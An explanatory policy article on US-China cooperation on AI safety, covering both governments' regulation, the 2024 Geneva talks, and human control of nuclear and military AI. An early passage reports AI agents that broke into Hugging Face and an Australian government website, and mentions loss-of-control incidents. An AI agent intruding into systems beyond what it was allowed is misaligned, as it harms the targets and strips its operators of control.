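# US-China cooperation on AI safety, and international AI governance without one or both powers

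## What AI safety cooperation means and where the two governments stand

Cooperation on AI safety between the United States and China is anything the two countries' governments, scientists and companies do together to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The harm may come from an accident, deliberate misuse, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The two countries build the world's most capable AI systems, called frontier models, with American companies in the lead. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, starts from the fact that each side regards AI as critical to their contest for supremacy but still has reasons to want the other's systems to be safe.

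Those reasons come from harms that cross borders no matter who causes them. Some AI accidents have already crossed borders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later admissions included the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that in his view show a loss of control.

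The usual example of misuse by a non-state group, still hypothetical, is a terrorist organisation using a model to help develop a biological weapon. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview that the Brookings Institution published before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Kyle Chan points out that both countries are potential targets. Such a group would also look for the model that refuses least, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Strict safeguards on one country's models are much less useful if a lax model from the other country will answer the same question.

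Military miscalculation can happen without anyone intending harm. Chan worries that both armed forces will rush AI into operations at the expense of human oversight. During a crisis, an automated intrusion into a power grid could look like the opening of an attack even if no commander ordered it, and the targeted government would have little time to find out whether anyone had.

### Six steps of cooperation

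Governments could respond to these dangers together in several ways, listed here from those that require small concessions from each side to those that require very large ones.

1. Exchanging views. Officials explain which risks worry them and what they are doing about them. This takes people with a mandate to talk and enough knowledge to be worth talking to. It does not take trust. Sheehan concedes that Americans cannot accept a Chinese assurance at face value, but thinks that in conversation it often becomes clear whether the other side has put serious thought into a risk. With no information at all, leaders in both capitals will assume that the rival has dropped every precaution in order to win.
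2. Warning of incidents. One government tells the other about a serious accident or attack, as the two agreed in September 2026 to do through an incident channel. Both need a staffed contact point, a shared idea of what counts as serious, and the willingness to own up to an embarrassing failure. They also need to know about the incident themselves, which depends on what their companies report to them.
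3. Sharing test methods. Here specialists compare ways of finding out whether a model can, for instance, help design a new pathogen or evade a human operator. The difficulty is that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is a ratio: a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is one that Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt. Where the details are too sensitive, the talks can stay with general approaches.
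4. Parallel domestic rules. Each government regulates its own developers for its own reasons, whatever the other does. No agreement is necessary, only the will and the legal power to act at home.
5. Common standards. The two sides adopt the same definitions of dangerous uses and the same minimum safeguards, which would close off safety arbitrage. Chan has a nonbinding version in mind. Even that requires a body on each side that can evaluate models and also speak for its government.
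6. Binding limits with verification. Both governments accept a ceiling on what their developers or armed forces may do, along with some way for each to check that the other complies. Each would have to expose part of a secret and valuable industry, or else find a check that exposes nothing important. Sheehan considers binding agreements with real teeth probably impossible for now and treats them as a bonus. Chan expects neither side to accept binding limits on its military AI.

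The list is ordered by how much each government commits to its rival, not by how much safety results. Good domestic rules in both countries could prevent more accidents than any hotline, though neither government would have any obligation to the other. Sheehan's argument for what he calls "AI safety in parallel" is mainly that the most important decisions are made within each country, and that talks help each make better ones. The weakness of this approach is that either government can drop its rules as soon as they slow it down in the race, without breaking any promise. Sheehan acknowledges that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

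Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a mid-2026 briefing on the planned talks between the two governments, raises a more practical worry. It finds that in both countries the agencies with authority lack the specialised skill to test frontier models, and the people who can test them have no authority. If that is right, even two willing presidents would have trouble getting past the second or third step, because nobody in the talks could both understand a technical commitment and deliver on it.

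### The American system

No federal statute requires American developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, so testing depends on voluntary agreements. The government's main source of expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, but CAISI cannot license a model or delay its release. Separately, the Energy Department and its laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

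In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match an order of 29 September in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

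The center still releases some work through partners. In late October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center, after trying it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that even when models recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, they mostly answered it. Scale withholds the questions so that no model can learn them in advance. This is a reason to expect governments to share testing methods more readily than the tests themselves, since a test becomes less useful to everyone once the other side's developers have seen it.

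A second, more secretive track began on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may choose those partners together with the government. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order expressly states that it does not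 authorize mandatory licensing.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalised the framework for these tests by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* noted that the White House had still not published the text on 10 September, a day after Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking for its release. An obvious motive for keeping the benchmark secret is that a published threshold could reveal something about American offensive and defensive cyber operations. But while the benchmark stays classified, Chinese officials have no American threshold to compare with their own, so the two countries cannot set common standards for cyber abilities.

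The third element is a set of company promises. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of protection:

- internal controls on what models can do, in training and in use;
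- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of all the others and sees that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Still, OpenAI has cited it in giving four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unreleased models, training data and its researchers. AP points out that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them.

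Some parts of this system are compulsory. State laws require reports of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has similar provisions. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department also used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, for fear that adversaries would get around its safeguards. The gap that bears most directly on China is the lack of a federal duty for laboratories to report incidents. Without one, American officials have to rely on state reports, their agencies' own discoveries or a company's goodwill to learn of an accident that Beijing ought to hear about. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI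 risks, is to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and hacking incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### The Chinese system

Chinese developers face legal duties from the start. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs a filing and registration system that serves as the main clearance for generative AI services, and requires security assessments from developers of the underlying large language models. Experts from companies, universities and government write technical standards to accompany the rules. Sheehan calls this the most extensive and detailed body of AI regulation in the world and thinks it did not dramatically slow innovation.

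Most of this system grew out of a concern with online information. The early rules covered how AI creates and spreads content, so that it would not disrupt existing censorship. Regulators later applied the same tools to labels for AI-generated material and to companion chatbots, and they have begun work on safeguards for AI agents. The head of the CAC is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A model may therefore pass a compulsory test in this system without anyone having checked whether it could help build a weapon.

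China addresses these dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2024 and updated to version 2.0 a year later. The new version covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, adds loss of control, and grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. No Chinese agency has both the skill and the authority to test for these risks, though laboratories may test voluntarily. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which was launched in February 2025, is a network of institutes, although it can look from abroad like a Chinese version of the US CAISI. Several of its members do testing, but the association does none itself.

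Beijing can require tests but aims them largely at content, while Washington has more experience testing for dangerous abilities but lets developers decline. Asia Society attributes both gaps mainly to institutions lagging behind a fast-moving technology. That seems only partly right for the American side, where some obstacles would remain even with more staff and a clearer mandate. The June order stops short of mandatory licensing by choice, since its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and CAISI lost a director in April because of his past employer.

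### "Safety", "security" and "controllable"

In English, safety usually means protection against unintended harm, and security means protection against an adversary. American official language has shifted toward security. The title of President Biden's 2023 order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, included both ideas. Trump's June 2026 order does not contain the word "safety", and its stated aim is that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly". The order's idea of security includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, which in AI largely means China. Some of the earlier emphasis on safety returned with the September accord, under which every company is responsible for developing its technology "safely".

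Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Official translators render it as "safety" in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a cybersecurity committee produced. They render it as "secure" in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, where Beijing calls for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". "Controllable" (*kekong*) primarily means that people can direct and stop a system, which is close to the American worry about loss of control. In Chinese industrial policy, the word also describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. American texts have no set equivalent for "controllable", and the nearest is the accord's provision that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

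This matters when officials have to agree on an agenda. An American delegate will think "AI security" means hacking and stolen technology, much of which the United States blames on China, while a Chinese delegate may think it includes political content online. Naming a specific danger avoids most of the confusion. Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest early subject, because both governments list them in official documents and neither wants knowledge of them to reach third parties. It considers cyber operations especially sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. The Energy Department's nuclear assessments would therefore suit a first exchange with China better than the cyber benchmark at the centre of the June order.

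### Governance with a power missing

Other governments have not waited for the United States and China to agree. International rules or institutions that lack one or both countries are partial governance, and what they can achieve depends on who is missing.

China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network's members can compare methods with the United States, whose companies lead the field, but they have no say over Chinese models. The United States does not belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026, and it stays out of or opposes some of the UN's work on AI. Such bodies can give a voice to many countries that have no frontier laboratory, but they cannot commit the developers of the most capable systems. Neither power takes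 part in European Union legislation, and neither would belong to a coalition of middle powers, meaning states with enough wealth, technology or market size to affect how AI develops.

Rules made without a government's participation can sometimes still bind its companies. An American or Chinese developer that sells in Europe has to follow European law there, although neither the US nor China voted on it. Foreign regulators have much less leverage over a model that stays inside its developer's own data centres, as many do for months before release. Models can also do harm during testing, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

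## The 2024 Geneva talks

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It was meant only as an exchange of views, the least demanding kind of cooperation, and no second round followed.

The talks came out of a meeting between President Biden and President Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists three deals from that summit: talks on AI, contacts between the two militaries, and cooperation against fentanyl trafficking. In January 2024, Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Bangkok. Magnier's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reports that they made progress on starting the AI dialogue in the spring.

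### Two agendas

American officials told reporters before the talks that they wanted to compare views on the technical risks of advanced AI, each country's domestic approach, and international governance. They did not expect a joint statement. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) quotes one of them ruling out joint research and adding that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies included the export controls on advanced chips. The officials also planned to raise China's use of AI. In CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, one of them said that China's rapid deployment of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

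The Chinese foreign ministry announced a looser agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item left room for discussion of the chip controls. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had instead expected the most fruitful discussion to be about social problems caused by AI and its use against crime and terrorism, in an article CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*.

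Before the talks began, the United States had ruled out discussing the subject China resented most and added one that China was bound to take as an accusation.

### Seven hours in a hotel

According to The Japan Times (2024), about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, and both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese foreign ministry's account, names Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, as their Chinese co-chair.

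The two governments published separate summaries. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the Americans had stressed safe, secure and trustworthy systems and raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". It closed by affirming the need to keep lines of communication open. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that Watson did not specify the kind of misuse.

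CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives Beijing's account of the talks. It describes an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange, presents the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, and records China's "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". It also says both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI and remained committed to what the presidents had agreed. That commitment is hard to test because neither readout mentions a follow-up meeting, a working group or a specific risk that the two sides had agreed to study.

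Participants have since provided some details missing from the readouts. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Center says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously while "the Chinese side decided to play for geopolitical advantage", though he also calls his counterparts professional and courteous. Sullivan concedes in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* that Geneva produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

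These accounts are all American, and most come from people with a stake in the meeting's reputation. But the Chinese readout supports them on the main point, since it also features the complaint about restrictions prominently.

### Who was in the room

A common explanation is that the wrong people met. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says that Washington brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while Beijing brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give a similar account and add that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. However, neither readout mentions military uses, and the American list of participants includes no defence ministry.

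The list of delegations in the White House statement also suggests that the contrast between American technicians and Chinese diplomats is too simple. The Chinese delegation included officials from the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Asia Society goes further and says that the Geneva talks sorely lacked technical expertise. An official from a technology ministry need not be a technologist, though, and the statement names no one below the two American leaders.

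The American leaders, Chhabra and Center, handled technology, while Yang, who led the Chinese side, handled relations with the United States as a whole. In May 2024, a Chinese diplomat with that job would have had to complain about chip controls in any meeting with American officials.

### Why no second round followed

Biden had eight months left in office after the Geneva talks, but the wider AI dialogue did not meet again. His government continued to discuss the narrower military question of human control of nuclear weapons with Beijing, which led to the two presidents' statement on the subject in Lima that November. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

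Sullivan says that during the transition he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that the new administration took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem particularly interested. Asia Society attributes the dialogue's end to the way it was set up. Generalists at the National Security Council and the State Department ran it, and Center's position disappeared with the change of government, so no agency with its own expertise and authority had a reason to continue it.

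Sullivan's explanation seems stronger. A technical agency might have maintained a few contacts, but it would still have needed permission from a White House that wanted faster development and less talk of safety. The same administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which did have the expertise. The two governments went more than two years without an official conversation on AI, as Xiao (2026) complained from Tsinghua that September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. By then Trump and Xi had agreed to resume talks.

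### Talks that ended over something else

The Geneva channel lapsed because the United States lost interest, whereas China cut off many earlier dialogues over unrelated disputes. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, gives the example of August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending several military and law enforcement dialogues and the talks on climate change.

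Climate change is the most relevant item on that list to AI safety. It had nothing to do with Taiwan, both countries had an interest in it, and much of the work was technical. People say the same about AI safety today. If Beijing could drop climate talks to punish a visit by a politician whom the White House did not control, a narrow and useful agenda will not protect an AI dialogue either. Restoring military contacts also took time. The two countries' top generals held a call in December 2023, after Woodside and about sixteen months after Pelosi's trip. Early in 2024, Sullivan wondered aloud whether the revived contacts would last through "future turbulence", according to South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

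Kimmel lists other cases. Contacts shrank after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese jet collided in 2001. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. Calls about an AI accident during a dispute over Taiwan could also go unanswered.

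On the Chinese side, Xiao blames the dialogue's fragility on Washington's habit of adding sanctions and technology restrictions while asking for cooperation.

### Could a better design have worked?

Those who think so point out that much of what went wrong was avoidable. The two sides had not agreed on an agenda, their delegation leaders had different jobs, and no further meetings were scheduled. MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings that pair senior officials with specialists from the relevant agencies on both sides and exclude export controls. Instead of negotiating, each side would describe how it tests models for a short list of dangers, following Sheehan's idea of "safety in parallel". Singer would also start with testing methods, and would have AI companies help decide what American officials can safely disclose.

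Their best evidence is that China has changed since 2024. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the lab's results similar to his company's. Chinese researchers also published roughly 60 percent more papers a month on the safety of frontier models in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Chinese delegates who thought loss of control was a theoretical problem would have had little to say about it even at a well-planned meeting, but their successors can draw on colleagues who test for it. Even Center, who expects little from Beijing, agrees that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that the leadership speaks about them more openly.

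According to the same article, only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results alongside any release over the past year.

A sceptic would answer that Beijing chose its delegation and talking points, and that if it sent a diplomat because it wanted to complain about chips, changing who attends will not help. Xiao says that Beijing has consistently called for technical engagement over politicised discussion, which is hard to reconcile with the attendees' recollections of Geneva. Xiao also admits that, as of September 2026, China had not publicly set out an agenda for the new dialogue.

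Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six experts who had taken part in unofficial ones, how likely talks on each of twelve AI safety topics were to be productive. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll covered only thirteen people, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, so it can't show which group is right, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing for a government are less optimistic than those who have not.

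### Does Beijing gain when talks stall?

The sceptics' case extends beyond Geneva, and Kimmel describes it fairly without sharing it. They argue that long talks delay changes to the status quo, which in some fields is what China wants, and let it present itself as a responsible power while putting off binding rules. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in earlier negotiations, in which Beijing says it is behind and obtains easier terms on that ground. Many in Washington now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and in the cybersecurity talks under President Obama. Those talks led to a 2015 promise that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side would trust the other to judge intent. Sullivan, who defends dialogue, says it took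 more than a year to agree on the one sentence about nuclear weapons.

Sullivan gave a more innocent explanation for the slowness. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders authorised the AI talks in earnest but felt much less urgency, because they saw AI mainly as something to spread through the economy and found the extreme risks abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was that uninterested in the most advanced systems. Chinese officials suspect Washington of the same bad faith that the sceptics see in Beijing. Sullivan says they view any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and The Korea Times cites a warning from a social media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

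Former American officials also argue that even unproductive meetings give Washington a better view of China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Kimmel accepts the sceptics' complaints as fair but replies that China still has its own reasons to prevent some dangers, such as terrorists with a biological weapon.

The delay argument fits Geneva badly. A stalled negotiation helps Beijing only if Washington holds something back while it waits, and Washington had announced before the 2024 talks that its technology controls were not negotiable. The talks took only a day of US officials' time. Washington also later let the channel lapse, which is odd if Beijing was the side that wanted to prolong the talks.

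Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, so that the experts have enough confidence to work. If Washington agreed, every scheduled meeting would protect Chinese companies from new restrictions for a few weeks, and a government that wanted delay would have a good reason to keep scheduling meetings. If Washington refused, Beijing might cancel the talks, as it cancelled the climate talks in 2022.

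## Human control of nuclear weapons and military force

In Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. Beijing's readout contains the same commitment, which is the most specific one on military AI that both governments have published. The two leaders also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but neither government explained what that would involve.

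Chinese and American experts agreed before their presidents did that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been running an expert dialogue on AI and national security for about five years when Brookings published *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* shortly before the Geneva talks, and both teams had accepted the principle by then. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match a promise to this effect by the United States, Britain and France. Xi did so in Lima, in a statement that did not include Russia.

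### What the Lima sentence leaves out

The sentence rules out a machine that orders a nuclear launch on its own, but it does not cover the earlier stages of the long process that leads to a launch decision.

Lima's most serious omission is early warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five. Suppose software had instead combined the satellite data with other signals and sent the Kremlin a single high-confidence warning. Lima would allow such a system because a human would still decide whether to fire back, even though that decision would be based on a false warning.

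It also allows AI to give targeting advice. A program could list possible strikes, estimate the deaths from each and rank them. A president who then picked one of three options would have made the decision, but the software would have determined the options.

The sentence does not cover conventional weapons, even where they could start a nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Beijing might see an automated conventional strike on DF-26 launchers as an attempt to destroy part of its nuclear force.

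American policy at the time went further than the statement Xi accepted in Lima. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The Lima statement does not include "informing", which covers early warning and at least some targeting advice.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

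Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a regional summit, and spent much of the meeting on trade and the wider relationship. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes as the lead American official on relations with China, told CNBC that they had also agreed on a limit for military AI. Bessent used the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the limit from the same interview:

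- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. Taken literally, the one about "any military decisions" would ban the automatic guns that many warships use against incoming missiles because a human would be too slow to fire them. Neither president is likely to have meant that. The ban on autonomy in "major military actions" would still let machines carry out small strikes. Bessent did not define "major", so it is unclear whether an automated cyberattack on a power grid would count. The rule about launching an operation is looser still, because a general could order a campaign and let software choose every target in it.

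According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only a related remark by Xi that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is a proposal about AI in general and does not mention armed forces. The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but no agreement on AI.

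*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), the longer Chinese-language version, repeats Xi's line and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on agricultural products, energy and super intelligence. It names four Chinese officials who attended, none of them a military officer.

Xi had used almost the same words at the White House two months earlier, in September, when he called for AI development to be "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). His Shenzhen remark is therefore weak evidence of a new understanding about weapons. Readouts often leave things out, so he may have gone further in private. The published accounts also fit the possibility that he repeated his usual line and the Americans took it as a commitment about war, which it would logically include.

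Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not describe them or say when negotiations would take place. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

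An obvious place to put it in writing was the joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin issued in Shenzhen on the same day, which ends with a paragraph on nuclear weapons. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promise a dialogue on nuclear risks but do not mention AI or human control. Repeating the Lima sentence there would have added Russia's endorsement.

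### Two minutes to approve a strike

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao also complained of a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war. The following invented scenario is set during a naval standoff near Taiwan and could happen to an officer on either side.

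1. A decision-support system, which collects sensor data and proposes actions, combines a satellite image, a radio intercept and a radar trace. It classifies six vehicles on the coast as missile launchers preparing to fire at a ship.
2. The system predicts that they will fire in two minutes and recommends destroying them first. The officer on duty sees a map, a confidence figure of 95 percent and two buttons, one to approve and one to reject.
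3. She wants a second source. A drone would need ten minutes to get there, and the analyst who could read the original image is busy with other alerts. All she can do is look at the same image, on which the system has already drawn six red boxes.
4. She thinks about what happens if she is wrong. If she rejects a correct warning, 300 sailors may die, and the record will show that she overrode it. If she approves a mistaken one, she will have followed procedure.
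5. With twenty seconds left, she approves. The vehicles turn out to be fuel trucks, and the other government has just seen an unprovoked attack on its territory.

Her approval satisfies all three of Bessent's versions, because a human was involved and the system did not act autonomously. But a timer that pressed the button after 100 seconds would have produced the same result.

If the confidence figure is accurate and 95 of every 100 such recommendations are correct, approving all of them is the sensible policy for an officer with no information of her own. She cannot tell which five are wrong, and most of the recommendations she rejected on instinct would probably be correct. To exercise judgement, she would need evidence from outside the system, enough time to use it, knowledge of how the system tends to fail, and commanders who will not punish her for a reasonable refusal. The people who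 design the software and train the staff decide all of these months earlier.

A person can approve a strike with little time to check the computer's judgment. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a hostile missile. The Patriot crew shot it down, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed his account and said that its rules require analysts to check targets independently. Both sides agreed that humans approved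 the strikes, so outsiders could not tell from the rules alone how carefully officers had checked each target.

### Why nobody outside can check

If the officer's government let a foreign inspector into the command post, which is hard to imagine, the inspector would find a console with an approval button, a manual that requires someone to press it, and a log with the officer's name and the time. The log would look the same if the officer had watched that stretch of coast for a week and had good reasons to approve.

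The requirement for human approval may also be just a software setting. A government could leave it on in peacetime, show it to visitors and switch it off on the first day of a war. Older arms control agreements limited things satellites can count, such as missile silos and bombers, but satellite images can't show whether a launcher needs human approval to fire.

An inspector would learn more from statistics. If officers had approved all 1,000 of a system's recommendations, taking an average of eight seconds each, their approval would clearly be a formality. But a rival could also learn from those figures how quickly the system works and how heavily its users rely on it, and a rival planning to deceive the system would want to know both.

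The lack of a shared definition of human control makes all this harder. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets officials decide what is appropriate. In UN talks, China has proposed banning only a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To fall in this class, a weapon would have to meet several criteria, including operating without human control throughout its mission and being impossible to stop once started, so the ban would not cover a weapon that its operators could shut off.

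The experts in the Brookings dialogue have been compiling a glossary, and its first six terms include "autonomy and automation" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions each government had already published instead of seeking a common one. That was probably wise, because a compromise definition might have hidden the disagreement. Their approach also suggests that the two governments have far to go before they could jointly define "a human being involved".

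### Who endorsed what

Both governments have also faced these questions in larger forums, where other countries drafted most of the texts. The Netherlands and South Korea started the main series of meetings, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, in 2023. None of the texts below is legally binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
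| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | For | For |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
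| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

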